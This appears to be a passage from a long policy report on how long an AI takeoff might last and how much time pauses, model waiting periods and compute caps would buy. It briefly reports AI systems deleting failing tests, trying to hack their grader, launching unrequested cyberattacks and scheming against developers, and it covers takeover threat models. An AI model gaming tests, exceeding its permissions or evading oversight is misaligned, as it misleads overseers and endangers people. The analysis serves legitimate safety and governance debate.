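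The dates moved later in December 2025 largely because the forecasters found problems in their old model of progress towards automated coding. It didn't properly account for ideas getting harder to find, so in the model a lasting doubling of research effort doubled the pace of progress forever. A bug also exaggerated how much AI would help before it could code on its own. Fixing the treatment of automation added about two years to Lifland's date, and other changes added about three more. Kokotajlo's date moved less, and in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog he said it had moved from 2027 to 2029.

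In April 2026 the predicted dates moved earlier again. Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their assumed doubling time for METR's time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and he cut the length of the tasks he thought an AC would need to complete with 80% reliability from three years of a person's work to one year, according to the AI Futures Project. The predicted time from AC to TED-AI hardly changed.

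The August update relied more on how much AI speeds up programmers. Its simplest version assumes that the speed-up factor minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo thought that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the factor minus one was doubling every five months, and that an AC would make programmers 20 times as fast. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The full model gave earlier dates, partly because it lets AI speed up its own improvement.

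The August update also shows why arrival dates are a poor guide to the length of takeoff. The forecasters moved their dates for AC, when AI takes over coding, about two quarters earlier. But takeoff in their simulations became somewhat slower, because they added the time it takes to train a new AI with better algorithms, which their model had left out.

### The November revision

METR's report on Anthropic came out less than three months later. Lifland and colleagues also derived an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 from it, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. They used several methods to date SAR, and they all now expected it in 2027. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

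| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report for themselves | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that AI handles at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra research speed gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations that reach an acceleration of 1.7 by November 2026 | February 2027 |

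They also used a simple model by Davidson, which gives superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can keep progress accelerating.

The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, which should make their dates too late. But staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them, which would make the second date too early. The third method extrapolates a long way from a short record. Anthropic says that its AI model Claude led more than 26% of its AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. A share rising that fast could reach nearly 100% within a year, or its growth could slow when only the hardest work is left.

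The February 2027 date may be the least reliable of the five, although it comes from the most detailed model. Even under Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive in the group, an acceleration of 1.7 by November had less than a 4% chance. The forecasters kept only the simulations that match that acceleration, so they are relying on a small and unusual part of their own forecast. If the model was wrong about how automation speeds up research, those simulations may have reached 1.7 for the wrong reason. When the forecasters also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later, because AI's contribution had to grow more slowly than in most of the simulations selected on the November figure alone. They looked for why their model had missed the acceleration but reached no firm conclusion.

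It is less clear whether the METR report should also shorten forecasts of takeoff itself. In the AI Futures Model, takeoff tends to be faster when it starts earlier, since AI that improves quickly before it takes over research usually improves quickly afterwards. Among Lifland's December simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% have research speed-ups that double even faster than in the 2025 forecast, compared with 17% of all his simulations. By this reasoning, the news from Anthropic should roughly double the weight we give to the fastest takeoffs.

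Kokotajlo was not sure the link is real. He suggested that a later takeoff might be extremely fast, because companies would have huge numbers of chips by then. He also trusted the model less for takeoff than for arrival dates, and thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than better measurements would. So the November evidence is some reason to expect a shorter takeoff, but a much stronger reason to expect an earlier one.

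### Cotra, Christiano, Patel and Mowshowitz

Cotra starts from her estimate of a roughly tenfold speed-up for researchers at Anthropic. She reasons that better AI will speed them up further, which will bring the next improvement sooner. If this keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year of November 2026. TED-AI did not exist in November 2026, so the whole takeoff would take less than a year. Most of the disagreement about bottlenecks and returns to research is over whether the speed-up will keep compounding.

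Christiano warns that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months, but we can't infer the length of takeoff from that warning. An AI might be able to take over without being vastly better than people at everything, especially if companies had given it control of their computers.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, Patel (2026) wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now thinks AI as good as the best people at AI research is at most a couple of years away, possibly only a couple of months. He expects AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Patel calls this superintelligence, but this report calls it TED-AI, so his forecast is about when takeoff begins. He also expects automated research to fit a great deal of progress into a single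 year, which suggests he would expect a short takeoff.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 a little below 50%. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028. He thinks SAR would lead quickly to TED-AI or beyond. He considers superintelligence in 2027 a serious possibility, but complains that some people who ignored months of similar statements from AI companies are now overreacting by treating it as the expected outcome.

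### Who expects longer?

Most people who doubt these forecasts dispute when takeoff will start, and few estimate how long it would last. Tadepalli earlier wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, but he became less comfortable with that position. His main objection, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), is that METR studied the automation of AI research, while people with long timelines usually doubt the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything. They think this depends on collecting data from other fields, and METR's report contains no evidence about that step.

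This is a good objection to a 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, but its effect on the length of takeoff is less clear. As with any lagging skill, a late TED-AI may leave a shorter distance to ASI. However, getting from the best doctor's level to far beyond it may take even more data than reaching that level did. In Bodkin's model, slow progress on judgement delays TED-AI without making the later stage especially long.

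Groups of forecasters have generally expected less acceleration than individual AI specialists. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) how likely AI progress would be to speed up threefold if AI were beating human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The median expert gave 20.5% and the median superforecaster 18%. They thought it unlikely that companies would add chips much faster, and expected any acceleration to come mainly from improving models after their initial training.

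The worked examples are based on a threefold acceleration at the start of takeoff, so these forecasters would presumably have found a fast takeoff unlikely too. But an AI that can do a month-long project is much less capable than a TED-AI, and the forecasters answered before the acceleration at Anthropic.

Academics have been even more sceptical about dates. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median forecast of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for machines that can fully automate every occupation. These milestones are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap mostly shows that the respondents had not thought much about the question. These dates deserve little weight, and the answers don't cover the length of takeoff.

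### How much should we trust the forecasts?

The recent forecasts are not fully independent. Cotra thanks Greenblatt for help with her modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Patel worked through much of his essay with Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Bodkin adapted the AI Futures Model. All of them, and Mowshowitz, were reacting to the same METR report, and outsiders can't see most of its evidence. If METR's estimate is too high, many of these forecasts will be wrong too.

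The AI Futures forecasters deserve credit for publishing numbers that others can check and for explaining their mistakes, but their record on the speed of AI research is erratic. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that in early 2026, AI's effect on research was only 17% of what *AI 2027* had predicted for that time. It argued that the overall figure of 65% came mostly from things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The forecasters' side noted in reply that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction. By November, the forecasters thought AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario.

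Some of that swing is probably real, since AI improved a lot in those months. But much of it must come from the difficulty of measuring AI's contribution to research, the quantity that matters most for takeoff. An error that large could easily move a forecast from one side of 2.5 years to the other.

Recent forecasts of AI progress have tended to be too slow. In August 2025, Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that full automation of AI research before 2028 would mostly require a trend-breaking breakthrough. He has since revised his forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored many forecasters against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts did better but were still too slow. The heads of AI companies were slightly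 too optimistic. Todd found that anyone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to eighteen months would have done well.

This record is a reason to discount the low figures from superforecasters. It is weaker evidence about takeoff, because AI has not yet improved from expert level to far beyond it across many fields. People who correctly predicted eighteen months of progress in coding may have no special insight into how long that would take.

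Taken together, the forecasts suggest a roughly two in three chance that takeoff will last less than 2.5 years. The estimate based on Lifland's own view is 73%, and most of the newer forecasts predict a shorter takeoff than his median. But his simulations without his personal adjustments give about 52%, and the forecasts share so many assumptions that their agreement adds little evidence. Anything from 50% to 80% seems defensible, and someone who thinks a shortage of chips for experiments would cancel out most of AI's contribution could reasonably go lower.

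The time left before ASI depends on both when TED-AI arrives and how long the takeoff lasts. If TED-AI arrives at the end of 2027, a takeoff of less than 2.5 years would bring ASI before the middle of 2030. If it arrives in February 2029, as in Bodkin's slower case, the same takeoff could end as late as August 2031.

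## Why does the length of takeoff change the case for a pause?

Most people who want a pause want time with expert-level AI before anyone builds something much stronger. They would get that time anyway if takeoff lasted many years, but if it lasts nine months, as in several of the worked examples, a pause may be the only way to get it. A one-year pause would more than double the time available in a nine-month takeoff but add only a third to a three-year one.

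Some of the necessary work is slow even when everyone cooperates. A study as long as METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic would take up more than a quarter of a nine-month takeoff, and by the time METR published it, the models studied would be far behind the newest ones. Acting on warnings also takes time. If researchers catch an expert-level AI sabotaging its tests, they have to show that it wasn't a fluke, convince people outside the company and agree on a response. Legislatures are slower still. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026) thinks that even a nimble and competent government would have trouble responding if the world went from ordinary politics to the control of a superintelligence within a year or two.

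AI would speed up safety research too, which weakens this argument. If AI did safety research ten times as fast as people, nine months would contain seven and a half years of work. But that helps only if safety research speeds up as much as the research that makes AI more capable, and people still have to judge whether the results are right. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, Greenblatt and a co-author expect this need for human judgment to become the limit. They think smarter AI would add little past a certain level, because a careful company would have to hold its AI systems back until its staff understood the work those systems had done.

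### What several years at expert level would offer

Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, argued in the comments on MIRI's essay that a longer takeoff would mean superintelligence arrives in a world crucially different from today's. If AI about as good as people at broad skills such as software engineering exists for several years first, it would be far more obvious that AI is a huge deal. Researchers could study human-level AI to find out when serious misalignment appears and which remedies work. They could also have it do alignment research, or use it for jobs they wouldn't trust a superintelligence with, such as helping to guard against one. Human-level AI might be misaligned too, but Shlegeris thinks people could probably stop it from doing serious harm even if it tried.

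The essay's defender asked whether a three-year window with near-human AI would change the conclusion. Buck Shlegeris replied that he had analysed what such a window would change, and that he thinks it makes an AI takeover "3x less likely". He didn't show the analysis, so his reasons deserve more weight than the number. He also doesn't assume we will get those three years. He says his views on takeoff length are similar to the AI Futures Model's, which, with Lifland's settings, gives roughly even odds of a takeoff under 2.5 years. He has elsewhere put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%.

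In the same discussion, Greenblatt estimated a roughly 60% chance that AI won't scheme (secretly work against its developers) until somewhat after it overtakes top experts at nearly everything. In his most likely good outcome, people then have a decent amount of time with AI at this level, get it to do reasonable conceptual research and hand alignment work over to it. He thought this whole sequence was about 35% likely.

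Greenblatt used "a decent amount of time" to mean more than six to twelve months with AI that is very helpful for safety research. An eighteen-month takeoff counts as fast in this report, but it might be long enough for this plan. Other plans need longer. Greenblatt's roadmap also considers emulating human brains on computers, so that human minds could manage the situation at AI speed. Greenblatt estimates, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years even with huge amounts of AI labour. So nothing changes sharply at 2.5 years, and the difference between a two-month takeoff and a two-year one probably matters more than the difference between two years and three.

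*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% if strong international cooperation provides ten years for safety work, and at 75% if companies make almost no dedicated effort. These cases differ in effort and competence as well as time, so we can't attribute the whole difference in risk to time.

### Does the first critical try make length irrelevant?

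Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, answered Shlegeris with a story about a city raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn the city down. The keepers can learn a lot from a baby dragon, but they can't find out whether those lessons hold for an adult until it is strong enough to kill them. Whether the dragon grows up in a day or a decade, they have to handle the transition from baby to adult correctly the first time. Yudkowsky thinks raising a hundred dragons with different owners doesn't help, because someone still has to handle the same transition.

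Yudkowsky then used made-up numbers to show why he expects failure. In his example, two dozen things change between AI that is too weak to take over and AI that is strong enough. People notice twelve of them early and find another six by deliberately looking. Nobody foresees the remaining six, and they cause a third of the safety methods to fail. Yudkowsky doubted that even a society that tested this carefully would survive, and he thought ours was nothing like it. He therefore thought it didn't matter whether Anthropic gets two extra years to test its ideas.

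Someone at MIRI who had worked on the essay gave a more practical reason for leaving out takeoff length. They said nobody can be very confident about what happens between human-level AI and ASI, and they weren't convinced that a slow takeoff would be any safer. Shlegeris objected that readers still needed to hear about a slow takeoff, since many people who disagree with MIRI do so because they expect one.

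*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* collects several answers to Yudkowsky. Christiano accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn something from earlier experiments and failures. The philosopher Will MacAskill thinks the question of whether people could align a strong superintelligence is misleading. In a gradual takeoff, people would first have to align or control an AI slightly below human level, then use its help with the next, more capable one, and so on.

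Shlegeris agreed that some risk is unavoidable, but said the dragon story doesn't show that the risk is high. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even if nobody has tested it there. The risk depends on how AI that could take over differs from AI that couldn't. He suggested comparing the level of ability at which AI starts plotting against people with the level at which it could win. If plotting starts well below the level needed to win, people can catch it and try out remedies while the AI is still weak. If it starts well above that level, people will have help from AI that is more capable than they are and isn't working against them. The worst case is when AI reaches both levels at nearly the same time.

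That depends partly on how long takeoff lasts. Suppose the two levels are a tenfold gain in effective compute apart. Greenblatt estimates that 6.7 such gains separate the best human from ASI. Each would take over five months on average in a three-year takeoff, and about six weeks in a nine-month one. Researchers could run and repeat a serious set of experiments in five months, but hardly in six weeks. So even if the last step has to work the first time, a longer takeoff should improve the odds that it does.

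The argument from two dozen changes is weaker than it looks, because small differences in the odds of each step greatly change the overall odds. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue about this argument, gives an example with 24 steps that must all go well. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is 29% when each has a 95% chance, and 91% when each has a 99.6% chance. But the steps may not be independent, since a method that works in one unfamiliar situation is more likely to work in another.

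A reader of the dialogue suggested looking at developers' record instead. We can be more hopeful about fatal problems if developers keep preventing problems before they arise, but if they only fix problems after noticing them, we should expect them to fail to prevent the next one too. Yudkowsky has a good case on this test. He pointed out that one of Anthropic's Sonnet models was deleting tests that its code failed instead of fixing the code, a problem developers had not prevented. Shlegeris replied that if methods against such cheating worked well while AI slowly improved to the level of AI researchers, they would be pretty likely to work for one more tenfold gain in effective compute. But ASI may be nearly seven such gains away, so developers would have to check and repair their methods several times on the way, which again takes time.

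Yudkowsky conceded that if a couple more years of testing would be enough, the world might be able to get them by less drastic means than a worldwide shutdown, but he doesn't think they would be enough. Someone who agrees with him should want a very long halt whether takeoff lasts six months or six years. For someone who agrees with Shlegeris, the case for a pause depends heavily on how much time there would be without one.

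### Cotra's yardstick

In her February 2026 essay, Cotra argues that people disagree about how imminent the danger is, and about what governments should do, mostly because they expect different takeoff speeds. She imagines that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop physical technology. She then asks how many years of progress, at the average pace of the past 20 years, each calendar year would bring.

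On the fast view, AI improves itself to far beyond human level within months, while physical technology changes little. The AI then invents things in months, weeks or even days that people would have needed centuries to develop, such as molecular nanotechnology. On the slow view, AI also speeds up its own improvement, but only once machines have taken over the physical work of making chips and everything else AI needs. People would see physical changes earlier, though the world would still become unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who don't worry about extinction expect no takeoff at all, and think AI might make research modestly faster or just keep it from slowing down.

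The length of takeoff affects how dangerous a race would be. If a calendar year brings 400 years of progress, a country with a six-month lead in AI could have weapons two centuries ahead of everyone else's. If it brings two years of progress, the same lead would put its weapons only one year ahead. The length of takeoff also affects the value of delay. If takeoff is fast, slowing down might give people a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before they have to deal with that of 2200, and Cotra would gladly take that extra time.

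Cotra presents this as a suspicion and cites no survey. It seems to explain well why someone who fears extinction can't agree with someone who expects AI to add half a percentage point to economic growth. It explains less of the argument between MIRI and Redwood Research. Greenblatt said that takeoff speed was part of why he disagreed with MIRI's essay, but Yudkowsky and Shlegeris still disagreed about how well lessons from weaker AI carry over to stronger AI, even after assuming for the sake of argument that progress would be gradual. Cotra's slow view could also justify a pause, since a few years is not long to adapt to an unrecognisable world.

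### Could a pause make takeoff faster?

Some people oppose a pause because they want a slow takeoff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that many at the company thought the safest combination was AGI soon and a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives the best case its two authors could make for this view, though neither fully accepts it. If developers stop training larger models while factories keep making chips, unused computing power builds up, which researchers call an overhang. When training resumes, developers can use all the chips at once, and AI may jump ahead instead of improving step by step.

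The jump in AI capability after a pause could be large. In Bodkin's model, computing power grows 2.8 times a year. If that continued through a three-year pause that began when AI reached expert level, developers would have 22 times as much computing power at the end. If each tenfold increase improves AI by 4 standard deviations, the highest of the earlier estimates, using all of it for training would take AI two-thirds of the way from the best human to ASI. With Greenblatt's estimate of 1.2, it would take AI a fifth of the way. The extra computing power could also run more AI researchers and experiments, so the rest of takeoff would go faster too.

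A commenter on the post argued that pausing before takeoff gains time then but shortens takeoff itself. If chips and algorithms contribute equally to progress, chips will improve enough during a six-month pause to provide three months' worth of progress. People would then gain six months before takeoff but lose three during it, which is a bad trade if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it. It may well be, since researchers could experiment on much more powerful systems and regulators could see what they were regulating. Another commenter guessed that time during takeoff is worth ten times as much for alignment research. But the same reasoning favours a pause that starts once takeoff has begun, because it would add time when time is most valuable.

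The overhang argument is strongest against a pause that comes early, doesn't limit chip production and ends all at once. It mostly fails if governments also limit the supply of chips, or if developers may resume only in small steps. Chip makers might also produce fewer chips if nobody could train larger models, although companies would still want chips to run their existing models.

The cause of a fast takeoff also matters. One critic of the post objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so a company can't simply choose a slow takeoff. If better software is enough to take AI from expert level to ASI in nine months, using up spare chips now would make takeoff start sooner without making it much longer. The case for pressing ahead is stronger if progress depends mainly on adding chips, because developers would then have fewer spare chips left for a sudden jump.

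Ideas are harder to stockpile than chips. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 proposal for slowing AI down, one participant estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing. If so, researchers who couldn't do large training runs would make few important discoveries. Another participant feared that researchers would still find a far more efficient learning method that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. A limit on data centres would do little to prevent AI from being built that way.

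Davidson calls the accumulated computing power "dry tinder". Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) reports his worry and notes that part of the proposal's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction", a deterrent against breaking the agreement. Alexander raises a related problem with very long pauses. Chips and algorithms improve every year, so an AI that now takes a city-sized data centre to train might one day need only a university's computers. Governments couldn't then enforce an agreement by watching the big data centres. He concludes that a slowdown should have achieved its purpose within a few decades at most, which leaves room for a pause much longer than any takeoff considered here.

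### When is a pause worth its cost?

Suppose the risk of an AI takeover is 45% if takeoff is fast and 15% if it is slow. These numbers are illustrative, but they fit what Shlegeris has said. If the chance of a fast takeoff is two in three, the average risk is 35%. Suppose also that a pause cuts either risk by a third. But a pause might also delay cures for diseases, slow economic growth and give an advantage to rivals who don't pause. Suppose these harms together are as bad as adding 8 percentage points to the risk of takeover.

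The pause then removes 15 percentage points of risk if takeoff is fast, which is more than it costs, and 5 points if takeoff is slow, which is less. If *p* is the chance of a fast takeoff, the pause is worthwhile when

15*p* + 5(1 − *p*) > 8

which is true when *p* is above 30%. The table shows how this threshold moves if only the cost changes.

| Cost of the pause, in percentage points of risk | The pause is worthwhile if the chance of a fast takeoff is |
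|---|---|
| 4 | Anything at all |
| 6 | Above 10% |
| 8 | Above 30% |
| 10 | Above 50% |
| 12 | Above 70% |
| 15 | Never high enough |

Each extra point of cost raises the threshold for the chance of a fast takeoff by ten points, so the decision is much more sensitive to the cost of a pause than to the odds of a fast takeoff. If the chance of a fast takeoff is two in three, a pause is worthwhile as long as it costs less than 11.7 points. That limit is 10 points if the chance is 50%, and 13 if it is 80%. People who agree on everything else in the example could therefore put the chance at 50% or 80% and still reach the same decision, unless they think the cost is between 10 and 13 points.

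People who disagree about the length of takeoff may also disagree about the level of risk. If the risk is 45% however long takeoff lasts, which is closer to MIRI's view, a pause always removes 15 percentage points, so the length of takeoff doesn't affect the case for it. A sceptic who puts the risk at 9% for a fast takeoff and 3% for a slow one would find that a pause removes 3 points at most. If the downsides of pausing were equivalent to 8 points, the sceptic would reject it even if a fast takeoff were certain.

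An overhang changes the result by making a fast takeoff more likely. At a cost of 8, if the chance of a fast takeoff is two in three without a pause, the pause stops being worthwhile only if it raises that chance by more than 18 percentage points, to 85%. If the chance is one in three without a pause, a rise of 2 points is enough to make the pause no longer worthwhile.

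## How much time would the proposed slowdowns buy?

Most of the slowdowns that AI companies had adopted or proposed by the start of December 2026 were much milder than a pause. The best known come from two essays by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argues for pacing, or slowing the growth of AI's abilities without stopping it. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, gives two reasons. One is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other is what Amodei calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system grading their work. He worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could take over the entire internet.

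Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of stronger ones. He considers today's models far more informative. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability and they used that time to advance alignment.

Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) instead outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI), and pacing of the frontier more generally. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days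 before using it to make later models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. It has committed to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving future models (Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). It also delayed pretraining its next Claude model from November to January (Gangwar 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). No particular incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay 2026). Amodei said the delay would give Anthropic time to improve security and alignment.

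### Why a 60-day wait may gain only 20 days

During a 60-day waiting period, a company continues its research with the previous model, which is usually only slightly worse. The wait therefore sets its research back only by the extra progress the new model would have allowed, rather than by the full 60 days.

Suppose building each new model takes as much research as people could do in 540 days without AI. The model in use today doubles the pace of research, and each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as its predecessor did. Model A has just finished training.

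| Newest model | Pace with newest model | Pace during the wait | Days to next model, no wait | Days with a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 times | 2 times | 180 | 200 |
| B | 4.5 times | 3 times | 120 | 140 |
| C | 6.75 times | 4.5 times | 80 | 100 |
| Total | | | 380 | 440 |

In the first 60 days, the company works at twice the human pace and completes 120 of the 540 days of work. It then switches to Model A and finishes the remaining 420 in 140 days. Model B is ready after 200 days instead of 180, a delay of 20 days. The waits for Models B and C also add 20 days each, for a total delay of 60 days. If research had stopped completely during the three waits, the total delay would have been 180 days.

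The time lost in each wait is

delay = length of wait × (1 − old pace / new pace)

If a new model doubled the pace of research, a 60-day wait would delay research by 30 days. If it raised the pace by only 10%, the delay would be five or six days.

If the example continues to six models, the delays add up to 112 days with 60-day waits and 28 days with 14-day waits. Häggström, who wants companies to stop outright, multiplied 14 days by six generations and got 84 days. He was deliberately generous in assuming no progress during the waits. Even so, he compared Amodei's offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

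Besides adding delay, a waiting period gives testers time with a model before it affects the next one. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a wait of 10 days, possibly rising to 90. The wait would start when a company sent an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. Until it ended, the company could use that version only for safety testing. To deal with companies that improve their models in many small steps, the rule would compare each new version with the last model to complete its wait, not with the version just before it.

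The proposal would let the company keep training the model during the wait. If the wait blocked training too, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and they would accumulate better algorithms they had not yet used.

### Two sets of results from one model

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's simulations of how waiting periods would delay SAR and TED-AI. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the project's latest takeoff model to estimate the delay to ASI.

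| Waiting period | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI | Delay to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The delay grows from left to right because more waits come before the later milestones. The two sets of results are consistent, but they come from the same model, so one doesn't confirm the other. The project's figures are medians of very wide ranges. They are also based on the generous assumptions that the 60- to 90-day wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Amodei's version would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so it might cause less delay.

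In Gould and Bostock's results, a 14-day wait delays ASI by 2.6 days per day of waiting, and a 60-day wait by 2.1. This is probably because a longer wait slows progress more, so the older model that researchers have to use is not as far behind as it would otherwise be. At 2.1 days per day of waiting, delaying ASI by a year would require a wait of nearly six months, and probably longer because the delay per day of waiting keeps falling as the wait grows. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals in their current form would not provide the extra year or two. That seems right for the waiting period at its initial length, though the agency could extend it and the other parts of the law might add time.

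In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had suggested a much longer lag, under which companies could not use a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after it finished training. The lag would also delay when AI could sabotage that research or align the next model to itself.

Most of the time gained comes before takeoff begins. If the 3.5-month delay to TED-AI refers to the 60-day wait, that wait delays TED-AI by about 107 days and ASI by 126, so it lengthens the takeoff by less than three weeks. The 14-day wait lengthens it by about nine days. Subtracting medians from separate simulations is crude, but the results suggest that waiting periods mostly give people more time to prepare for expert-level AI and little more time to work with it before ASI arrives.

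### Pausing a training run

Anthropic's pretraining delay is three times as long as its 14-day waiting period but gains much less time. Lifland reports that the pretraining delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the effect. The gain is small because Anthropic is postponing one training run and continuing the rest of its research. By January, its researchers should have better methods and probably more chips, so the postponed model will arrive later than planned but should be better than the one they would have trained in November. The waiting period gains more because it applies to every new model.

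OpenAI has also briefly paused some of its work. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The two pauses would have gained about 25 days if they had stopped all progress. They probably gained much less if researchers could keep developing ideas in the meantime, as Anthropic's can during its pretraining delay.

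### Capping the computing power for research

The AI Futures Project would rather limit how much computing power companies spend on making AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the example of a company that uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. Under their proposal, the company would move most of that 64% to serving customers, safety research and detecting misuse. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to set up a more durable policy.

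A cut from 64% to 15% leaves the company with less than a quarter of its research computing. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses Greenblatt's formula for software progress, in which research computing has an exponent of 0.45 and labour has 0.55. If only the experiments shrink, progress falls to about 52% of its previous pace. But the AI researchers also run on capped chips, and if their work shrinks in proportion, progress falls to 23%.

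The slowdown doesn't last, because a percentage cap allows research computing to grow along with the company's total supply. If that supply grows 2.8-fold a year, as in Bodkin's model, the company regains its original amount of research computing after about 17 months. From then on, it has at least as many chips for research as it started with, and better software. The cap therefore can't delay any milestone by more than about 17 months, unless regulators tighten it or chip supply grows more slowly. Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year is within that limit.

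In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested a stricter version, in which companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. Companies would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research, so that they couldn't easily use that research to improve capabilities in secret. By the same calculation, the maximum delay would be about 30 months.

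Tadepalli argues that growth in research computing may explain much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, which would make a cap more effective. Tadepalli estimates that AI contributed less than half of the acceleration, while METR guessed 80%. But the estimate assumes, based on Anthropic's strong incentive, that the company increased its research computing in proportion to AI's help. That is plausible, but a record of what the company did would be stronger evidence.

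Regulators would need to know how companies use their chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the fuller version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job, classify it as capabilities work or something else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. Dean and Larsen think extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means six percentage points of a company's total computing, it would still be a large error against a cap of 15%.

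Waiting periods need similar checks. As Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, a company could otherwise break almost any limit on research by using unmonitored chips. For instance, it could secretly run its new model on them during the wait.

The project only weakly prefers caps to waiting periods. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps as similar or slightly better, and warns that this judgement could easily change. A cap slows research immediately, whereas a waiting period has more effect in the long term. Ideally governments would use both, but if one is much more feasible, the post recommends pushing for that one. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger favours restricting the use of new models over moving computing power.

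The source of the computing power for safety research also matters. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking it from customers with taking it from capabilities research. Only taking it from capabilities research delays the end of takeoff. But in the baseline case, taking it from customers and doing more of the safety research early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the initial risk. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also slows capabilities research.

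This suggests that more safety research could help a great deal even if it gained no time. The result depends on how reliably computing power produces useful safety knowledge, which nobody has measured well. Gan's regulator can delay any capability only for a limited time, so the result provides little evidence about a delay of many years.

### Rules that depend on safety evidence

Amodei also wants to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland says the AI Futures Project disagrees and sees more promise in caps. Amodei's approach appeals because it targets dangerous models, whereas a fixed cap also slows research that turns out to be harmless.

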